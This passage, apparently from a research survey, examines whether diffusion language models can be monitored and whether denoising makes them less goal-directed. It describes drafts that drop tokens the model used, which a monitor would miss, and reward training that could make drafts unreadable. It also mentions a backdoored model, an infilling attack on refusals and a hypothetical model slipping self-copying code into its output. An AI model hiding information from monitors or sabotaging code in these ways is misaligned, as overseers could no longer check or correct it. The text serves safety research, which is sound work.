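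This resembles a search that keeps several candidate texts and later drops all but one. A monitor can list the candidates at each position, but may not be able to tell which ones belong together. Two candidates at each of 20 positions give more than a million combinations. The evidence so far is limited, because the two versions differed only in spacing and a number. Engels and colleagues looked for a case where the model held two sequences with quite different meanings but found no convincing example.

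#### The digit that vanished

In the most troubling case, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, the 13 that follows 5 and 8 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need the 3 to calculate the next term, 21.

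DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the puzzle by writing the 3 on the canvas, working out the later terms from it, and then replacing it with "Gold". The digit was necessary for the calculation but is missing from the finished text. In other attempts the 3 stayed, and "Gold" never ranked higher than second or third among the model's predictions.

Losing this digit hides nothing important, because anyone who has read the prompt can restore it. The same process could remove text that matters for monitoring, such as the real reason for a recommendation, but nobody has shown DiffusionGemma doing that. Asaria and colleagues found that its sampler withdraws accepted tokens, but we can't tell from their count how many of those tokens influenced other text before they disappeared.

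A provider could give the monitor the drafts as well as the answer. For a 4,000-token answer, the monitor would have to process about 49,000 tokens (about 16 canvases with 12 drafts each), even if it received only the top prediction at each position. This would make monitoring slower and more expensive, but it might also make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones, whose internal alternatives never appear as text. Engels and colleagues propose testing this.

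### Samplers that never revise

With LLaDA's standard sampler, a digit or any other token that influences a later step cannot vanish from the finished text. The sampler has no self-conditioning, so the network's only inputs at each step are the prompt and the canvas. The canvas contains only masks and kept tokens, and kept tokens never change.

In Nie and colleagues' formula for moving from one step to the next, a visible token stays the same with probability 1. Their pseudocode for keeping confident predictions gives every visible token a confidence of 1, the highest possible value, so that the sampler remasks new predictions first. As printed, the pseudocode seems to contain an error, because it remasks as many positions as should stay visible, which would mask the entire answer at the last step. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026)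 describes the rule without this error. *MDPO* (2025) confirms that both of LLaDA's remasking rules can remask only positions that were masked before the step.

The argument still holds when the network discards predictions. In the Eiffel Tower example, the network first predicted "is" and later "stands". But "is" never stayed on the canvas, so no later step received it. LLaDA would have to either leave the 3 somewhere in its answer or solve the "Gold" puzzle without it.

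The finished text doesn't show the order the tokens appeared in. The eight tokens of the Eiffel Tower answer, revealed two at a time, could have appeared in 2,520 different orders. The order can matter a great deal to a monitor. If LLaDA fixed its answer before filling in the reasoning, as it often did when Yeom and colleagues gave it limited space, the reasoning may be a justification of the answer rather than its source.

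The order is easy to record. If the software saves the step at which each token appeared, including the end-of-text tokens that it normally removes, anyone can reconstruct every canvas exactly. This doesn't work for DiffusionGemma, because its drafts contain words that don't appear in the final text.

#### Newer samplers give this up

The guarantee that revealed tokens stay in the answer comes from the sampler, and the same weights can run with a different one. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) ran LLaDA with a sampler that first generated 28 tokens of a 32-token answer. At each of the next 32 steps, the sampler remasked the tokens in which the model had the least confidence and filled the same number of positions. It then completed the answer. A token could therefore influence its neighbours and still be missing from the final answer.

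*MDPO* treats it as a flaw that kept tokens are permanent, and proposes a remasking rule that lets them change, which improved LLaDA's results. *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) describes a sampler that overwrites a visible token in the current block whenever the model is confident enough in a different one. Revision lets a model correct its early mistakes, but the finished text then no longer contains everything the model used. A developer who wants both revision and a record of the overwritten text could save the drafts.

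### Larger canvases and heavier reward training

DiffusionGemma's small canvas may explain much of the reassuring result. With a canvas of 4,096 tokens, the model could develop a whole chain of reasoning in any order and revise it throughout. Opaque serial depth would barely increase, because it grows with the logarithm of the canvas size. A canvas 16 times as long adds only four rounds of addition wherever the network sums over all positions. A developer who enlarged the canvas would therefore have to repeat the monitorability tests as well as the depth calculation.

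Reward training could make a diffusion model's drafts harder to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect drafts to be readable because ordinary training applies a single denoising step and compares the result with human text. That process doesn't reward drafts for being useful to later steps. If training instead runs several steps and scores only the end result, the model could learn to improve its score by putting information in its drafts that people can't read. PACT creates this kind of incentive by rewarding individual steps for improving the chances of a good final answer, but its published tests don't examine whether the drafts stay readable.

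DiffusionGemma went through one stage of reward training before its release, and Engels and colleagues could still read its drafts. They warn that much more reward training might change this. They attribute the drafts' readability partly to self-conditioning, which builds each vector from token embeddings. A model that passed on its raw internal state would lack this bias towards readable words.

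One way to check for drift is to replace a draft with a paraphrase and let the model continue. If the model uses only the ordinary meaning of the words, its performance should stay about the same. If performance drops, the original wording may have carried extra information, although unfamiliar text alone can also lower performance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this test for language models in general.

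If drafts did become unreadable, monitors could still examine the network's internal state. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), a study of models that reason in vectors instead of words, cites an experiment on a model with a planted backdoor. A simple classifier trained on the vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless. Outside testers can't use this method on closed models such as Mercury and Gemini Diffusion because they don't have access to the models' internals.

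No one appears to have repeated the monitorability comparison since June 2026, on DiffusionGemma or any other diffusion model. The audit was also not fully independent, since *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, by Engels, McDougall and colleagues, describes it as a collaboration between Google DeepMind's interpretability team and its text diffusion team. In August, Google DeepMind's technical report cited the audit and the study by Asaria and colleagues as showing that self-conditioning preserves the model's "algorithmic transparency". That claim goes further than either study. Asaria and colleagues measured when the sampler accepts tokens and how confident the model is in them. Engels and colleagues found the drafts mostly readable, but concluded that algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones.

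## Does denoising a whole sequence at once make a model less goal-directed?

Denoising a whole sequence at once probably doesn't make a model less goal-directed. A diffusion model can write goal-directed text just as an autoregressive model can, and denoising the whole sequence makes one kind of planning easier. The training text, the prompt, any reward training and the software around the model seem to matter more than the order in which the model fills in words. This answer rests mainly on argument, because no one appears to have measured goal-directedness in two models that differ only in how they generate text. A few evaluations from 2026 that used diffusion models as agents add indirect evidence.

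### The argument from architecture

The hopeful argument is that denoising makes a model less goal-directed because it only trains the model to restore damaged text. The target at every step is the original document, and nothing in training depends on what a restored word might lead to. An autoregressive model, by contrast, writes one token at a time, and each token changes the text that the next one continues. Like a chess player choosing a move, it could learn to choose a token for what it makes possible later.

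This fairly describes how a denoiser learns from text, but it also describes how an autoregressive model does. During training, an autoregressive model predicts the 50th word of a document from the 49 words a person wrote before it. When it predicts the 51st, it reads the real 50th word, even if it predicted a different one. Its guesses never change the text that follows, so this training can't reward a guess for its later results.

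An autoregressive model takes a series of actions only when it generates text, and a diffusion model also takes a series of actions during generation. Each denoising step changes the text that the next step takes as input, so researchers can treat denoising as a sequence of decisions and train the model with rewards.

### Goal agnosticism

A more careful version of the hope applies to text predictors in general. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a post on LessWrong, calls a system goal agnostic if it meets two conditions:

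- A random sample of its behavior has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction.
- It has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If we describe it as a rational agent, its preferences concern only how it turns inputs into outputs.

The post illustrates the conditions with two imaginary machines. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. With a switch to select between them, they form a system that meets the second condition, because it has no preferences until someone sets the switch. The system fails the first condition, because one of its two settings is disastrous. In a language model, the prompt acts as the switch. The post gives the example of a switch with 10^500 settings, only one of which produces DevilBot.

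An earlier post, *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, explains why training on prediction might produce such a system. If a model favored some words for their effects on the world, its probabilities would drift away from the true frequencies, and its loss would rise. Suppose that "yes" and "no" each follow a certain passage half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A model that leans towards "yes", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, has an average loss of

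$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.4 \approx 0.714$$

The difference is small, but training penalizes it. The masked diffusion loss also depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct word, so it penalizes the same bias. Neither condition for goal agnosticism depends on the order in which a model generates text, so a diffusion model meets or fails them for the same reasons as an autoregressive one.

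Other versions of the idea also attribute the lack of goal-directedness to training. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that predictors can understand the world without preferring any outcome, much as the laws of physics have no preferences. According to *by not desiring*, a language model that learns the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily make it goal-directed.

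#### What the claim leaves out

Goal agnosticism is a property of the underlying predictor, which can still play characters that have goals, such as a chess champion who chooses moves to win. The *FAQ*'s author acknowledges in the comments that an assistant built on a goal-agnostic model is almost certainly not goal agnostic itself. The hope is that people can choose and adjust the character because the underlying predictor has no goals of its own.

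Further training can also change the predictor. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that fine-tuning on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate on a knowledge test. The post treats this as a warning sign, not proof of goal-seeking. DiffusionGemma had a stage of reward training, so the argument for ideal predictors doesn't cover it. That argument fits the base versions of LLaDA and Dream better.

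A system without goals might still be unsafe. One commenter on the *FAQ* describes a very capable system that causes an irreversible disaster because it has no reason to check the consequences of its actions more carefully. The author agrees that this could happen and counts it as accidental misuse.

### Generative and episodic objectives

Another LessWrong essay, which uses GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples, argues that two features of the training objective keep such models safe. The objective is generative, meaning the model learns to produce text or images like those in its training data. It is also episodic, meaning the loss depends only on the current text and not on anything that happens afterwards.

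Suppose a very capable model is writing code. It could work out that hiding a self-copying program in the code would help it produce better text in future, and that sabotaging pesticide controls would increase the number of insects. The essay argues that both facts would have almost no effect on what the model writes, because its objective includes neither future performance nor insects.

This argument gives diffusion no advantage. The essay explicitly groups DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, with GPT-3 as systems that share the generative objective.

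A commenter replied that diffusion could be the more dangerous design. Robotics researchers use diffusion models to plan, and a strong diffusion planner might account for consequences much further in the future. If it had learned the wrong goal, it could pursue that goal competently in unfamiliar situations. The commenter did not expect this of autoregressive models, because they only have to predict the next element. Someone in the same discussion answered that a diffusion model for text still learns only to produce text like its training data, within a single short document.

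The commenter probably underrates next-word prediction. The best next word often depends on what comes later in the text, and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme a whole line ahead. But even if a model was trained only to restore text, its ability to make a beginning fit an ending can serve a goal once someone supplies the ending.

The protection described in the essay has also weakened since it was written, for both designs. It depends on nobody running the model's output during training, so that harmful code can never lower the loss. But reinforcement learning for programming commonly runs the code to score it, and training for agents scores the results of their actions.

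### Perfect models would write the same text

Suppose one document in a thousand in the training data is an email in which a con artist manipulates the reader into sending money. An autoregressive model that has learned the data perfectly writes such an email once in a thousand documents. A perfect diffusion model that reveals one token at a time does the same, because the chain rule gives a text the same probability whatever order its tokens are generated in. This also holds when the models are prompted, since both have learned the same distribution $p$ and give an answer $y$ after a prompt $c$ the probability $p(c, y)/p(c)$. Given the opening of the con artist's email, both would use the same tricks equally often, and any test of goals based on their output would give them the same score.

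Real models fall short of this ideal, so they can differ. They learn the data imperfectly, and the two small models in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* differed greatly in the variety of their output after training on the same data. Samplers that fill several positions at once also depart from the network's own distribution. The resulting mismatched words could make a scam email inconsistent and spoil the deception, but they would spoil an honest email too, and using more denoising steps would remove the protection. Later training can push either kind of model towards or away from pursuing goals.

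The argument doesn't cover prompts that never occur in the training distribution. For these, $p(c)$ is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and even a perfect fit to the data doesn't determine the answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, and its training scores can't show which. Two models that write identical text in familiar situations could likewise pursue different goals in new ones. Diffusion might affect how a model generalizes, but no one has shown in which direction.

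### Is refinement a kind of search?

Hubinger and colleagues also define an optimizer by its internal structure instead of its behavior. An optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. So two models could produce identical output even though only one of them is an optimizer.

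The denoising loop looks somewhat like a search. At each step, DiffusionGemma's sampler scores candidate tokens and keeps the best ones. The scores measure only how certain the network is about each token given the rest of the text, so persuasive text scores no better than other text unless the prompt makes persuasive writing more likely. The loop is therefore at most a search for probable text. Autoregressive models can also run such a search with beam search, a decoding method that extends several partial texts and drops the less probable ones.

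A search inside the network would be more worrying, because trained weights could compare plans by their results in the world. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would favor this. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on a model that will face $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in every situation, and spread the rest over the $N$ policies. The best choice is

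$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

With $P = 1000$ and an invented cost of $f(x) = x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, which is 5 bits for 10 kinds of situation and 20 bits for 40. More varied tasks therefore favor a learned search, whether the model writes by diffusion or one token at a time. Diffusion could change the best $x$ only by changing $f(x)$. If being able to revise the text made search easier to learn and halved the cost to $x^2/2$, the best $x$ would double, and denoising would make an internal optimizer more likely, contrary to the hopeful argument.

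Hubinger and colleagues discuss other conditions that affect whether a network learns to search internally. Storing intermediate results makes internal search easier, and both designs have a way to do this. DiffusionGemma passes drafts and vectors from step to step, while an autoregressive model can reread its own text. Built-in optimization makes learned search less likely, because a network has less need to learn a search that the surrounding software already performs. The denoising loop might count as such software, but only for the task of finding consistent text. Finally, predicting human writing may require a model of how people pursue goals, which a network could reuse in its own search. This applies to both designs, since both learn from human writing.

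### Planning by conditioning

A model can produce a plan without preferring any outcome if someone fixes the outcome and asks the model to fill in what led to it. Suppose a story begins with a traveler at a fork in the road. In the model's distribution, she goes right in 10 percent of continuations and reaches the harbor in 80 percent of those. She goes left in the other 90 percent and reaches the harbor in only 5 percent of those. A user fixes the last sentence as "She reached the harbor" and leaves the middle masked.

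| Path | Probability at first | Chance of reaching the harbor | Product | Probability once the ending is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.64 |
| Left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.36 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.125. Fixing the ending raises the probability of "right" from 0.10 to 0.64, although the model has no preference for harbors. The plan comes from the model's knowledge of what usually leads where, applied to a goal the user set.

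This is a moderate form of planning. A system that maximized the chance of reaching the harbor would always go right. The conditioned model still goes left 36 percent of the time, because left is the usual choice.

The model's plans also look more reliable than they would be in practice. Every completed story ends at the harbor because the user fixed the ending. A real traveler who followed the model's choice of path would arrive with probability $0.64 \times 0.80 + 0.36 \times 0.05 = 0.53$, up from the original 0.125.

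#### Diffusion planners in robotics

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built a planner on this principle. Their model, Diffuser, denoises a table with one column per moment in time, containing the state of the world and the action to take. It generates all the columns together, by sampling from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, h(\tau)$$

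Here $\tau$ is a whole trajectory, $p(\tau)$ is how likely it is under the training data, and $h(\tau)$ measures how well it fits what the user wants. In the harbor example, $p$ is the first column of numbers and $h$ is the second. To send a robot to a particular place, the software fixes the first and last states and the model fills in the rest, as in infilling. To pursue a reward, the software shifts each denoising step slightly towards trajectories that score higher. The robot carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

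Janner and colleagues chose this design because it suits the pursuit of goals. They note that although the future depends on the past, a good decision now depends on the desired future. A denoiser can take a fixed final state into account, but a model that generates states strictly in order of time can't. This is close to the opposite of the hopeful argument. Diffuser's network has no goal of its own and can serve many tasks, but the complete system of network, goal and robot is goal-directed.

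#### The autoregressive version

An autoregressive model can get the same 64 percent in at least two ways. One is to write 1,000 stories and keep the ones that reach the harbor. If 100 stories go right and 900 go left, about 80 of the first group and 45 of the second reach the harbor, so 64 percent of the 125 successful stories went right. The drawback is the extra computation, since only one story in eight is usable.

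The less demanding method is to put the goal before the plan. For example, a prompt can ask for a story that ends at the harbor. Decision transformers, which generate sequences of actions, start from the total reward that the rest of the sequence should earn. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* compares this number to a skill setting in chess, where a model trained on games at many levels can play at the level specified. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that such agents have safety advantages over other reinforcement learning agents but are somewhat less capable.

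Diffusion therefore makes planning by conditioning easier, but such planning was already possible without it. The user can fix a desired result anywhere in the sequence, with no special training and without discarding failed attempts. The infilling attack on refusals exploits the same ability.

Conditioning needs care whichever model does the filling in. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider it a promising way to get powerful and safe work out of language models, but warn that it raises several potentially fatal safety problems.

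### Diffusion models as agents

Software usually turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search query, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next action. Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *DLLM Agent* that diffusion and autoregressive models both act step by step in this way. A diffusion model denoises a whole action at once, but it still takes actions one after another, each shaped by the results of the last. Even if the argument that whole-sequence denoising makes a model less goal-directed held for a single canvas, it wouldn't apply to the loop.

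#### Failures and retry loops

In practice, the open diffusion models have been poor agents. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against two autoregressive models in text-based worlds. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Grid navigation | Average |
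|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (autoregressive) | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 45.0 |
| Ministral 8B (autoregressive) | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| Dream 7B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The diffusion models often repeated an action several times after it had failed. They also solved none of the tasks that required calling software tools over several turns, while Qwen3 solved 12.5 percent and Ministral 4.0 percent. Many of the diffusion models' tool calls had formatting errors. Lu and colleagues tried three automatic checks to repair the calls, but 86 percent still failed with all three.

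These scores can't show that diffusion models are less goal-directed, because a model that doesn't know how to reach a goal fails in the same way as one that isn't pursuing it. The models also differ in age and training, so the gap may have little to do with diffusion.

#### Swapping the goal

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, came closer to testing goal-directedness. They took 208 moments in household tasks when an agent had retried a failed action. For each one, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the repeated action and to a sensible alternative. They then replaced the task with ten others, one at a time, and checked whether the model's preference changed. It changed in 6.6 percent of the 2,080 comparisons for LLaDA and 44.4 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. LLaDA tended to favor the repeated action whatever the task.

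This seems to suggest that LLaDA's actions depend less on its goal, but the two models were trained differently, and Qwen selected the alternative actions. Because those alternatives fit the original task as Qwen interpreted it, changing the task would be expected to shift Qwen's preferences more than LLaDA's.

Qiu and colleagues blame the sampler for the loops. It keeps the most confident predictions first, and a copy of the failed action is an easy prediction because its words are already in the context. Their remedy reverses the question. For each candidate action $a$ in a situation $s$, they mask the words of the task $u$ and measure how well the model can restore them. The agent then picks actions with probability proportional to

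$$p(u \mid s, a)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it favors the best one. In practice, they use an average over the masked words as an estimate. An action that the model would repeat under any task reveals little about the task, so it scores poorly. If we applied the rule to the fork in the road with $\beta = 1$ and the harbor as the task, it would choose "right" with probability $0.80/(0.80 + 0.05) \approx 0.94$, because it ignores how common each path is.

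In LLaDA's best setting, this raised the share of household tasks completed from 8.7 to 16.2 percent. Retries became less frequent in all 16 settings tested across two diffusion models. The improvement required no training, so LLaDA's weights already contained information about which actions suit the task, but its usual sampler did not use it. If leaving that information unused makes LLaDA safer, the protection is weak, because a developer can remove part of it by changing a few lines of software and has a commercial reason to, since the change makes the agent more useful.

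#### A closer comparison

Zhen and colleagues compared a diffusion model and an autoregressive model from the same family, openPangu, both with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on the same records of agents at work and ran them in the same software, with up to 15 rounds per question. On 110 questions that required searching the Chinese web, the results were:

| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
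|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Rounds per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Questions with an explicit plan | 38% | 62% |
| Questions with an invalid action | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The equal accuracy suggests that the failures Lu and colleagues saw come partly from a lack of training for agent work, not from diffusion alone. The diffusion model also wrote out an overall plan more often, for example by dividing the task into smaller goals. If anything, this suggests more goal-directed behavior, although the model may not follow the plans it writes.

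Zhen and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models generate text, but the experiment can't establish this because the two models started from different weights and the diffusion model's fine-tuning included an extra autoregressive loss to keep training stable. Zhen and colleagues also report that the autoregressive agent did better on chains of linked facts and the diffusion agent on questions with several simultaneous constraints. Each agent answered only about 17 questions correctly, so this pattern is based on a few answers per category.

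Larger diffusion models are already more capable agents. On Inception's launch page for Mercury 3, a customer reports that the model completed half of 50 navigation tasks on live websites, taking as many steps as an unnamed leading model. Although this report comes from the maker's own marketing, it suggests that the near-total failures of early 2026 won't last.

### How to measure it

Methods for measuring goal-directedness exist, but researchers have developed them on autoregressive models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes and compared each move with the best possible one. Reflecting or rotating a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, as we would expect if it were responding to its goal rather than to surface details.

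A misleading object had more effect. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They also trained classifiers on the model's internal state and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal's position, and some of the model's upcoming moves.

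Behavior alone can mislead, so they recommend combining both kinds of evidence. They also cite a 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues that judges an agent relative to its abilities, so that weak skills don't count as a lack of goals. A comparison of diffusion and autoregressive models would need this correction because LLaDA and Dream perform poorly as agents.

DiffusionGemma would be a good model to test, because the same weights can generate text by diffusion or from left to right. Researchers could run the mazes in both modes, move the goal partway through, and count how often the next move changes to head for the new goal. They could count only mazes where both modes can name the shortest path when asked directly. A difference between the modes would then be due to the way the model generates text, not to its weights or an inability to solve the maze. The mazes would need to require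 some planning, and each run would need many moves, since a single move fits easily on one canvas.
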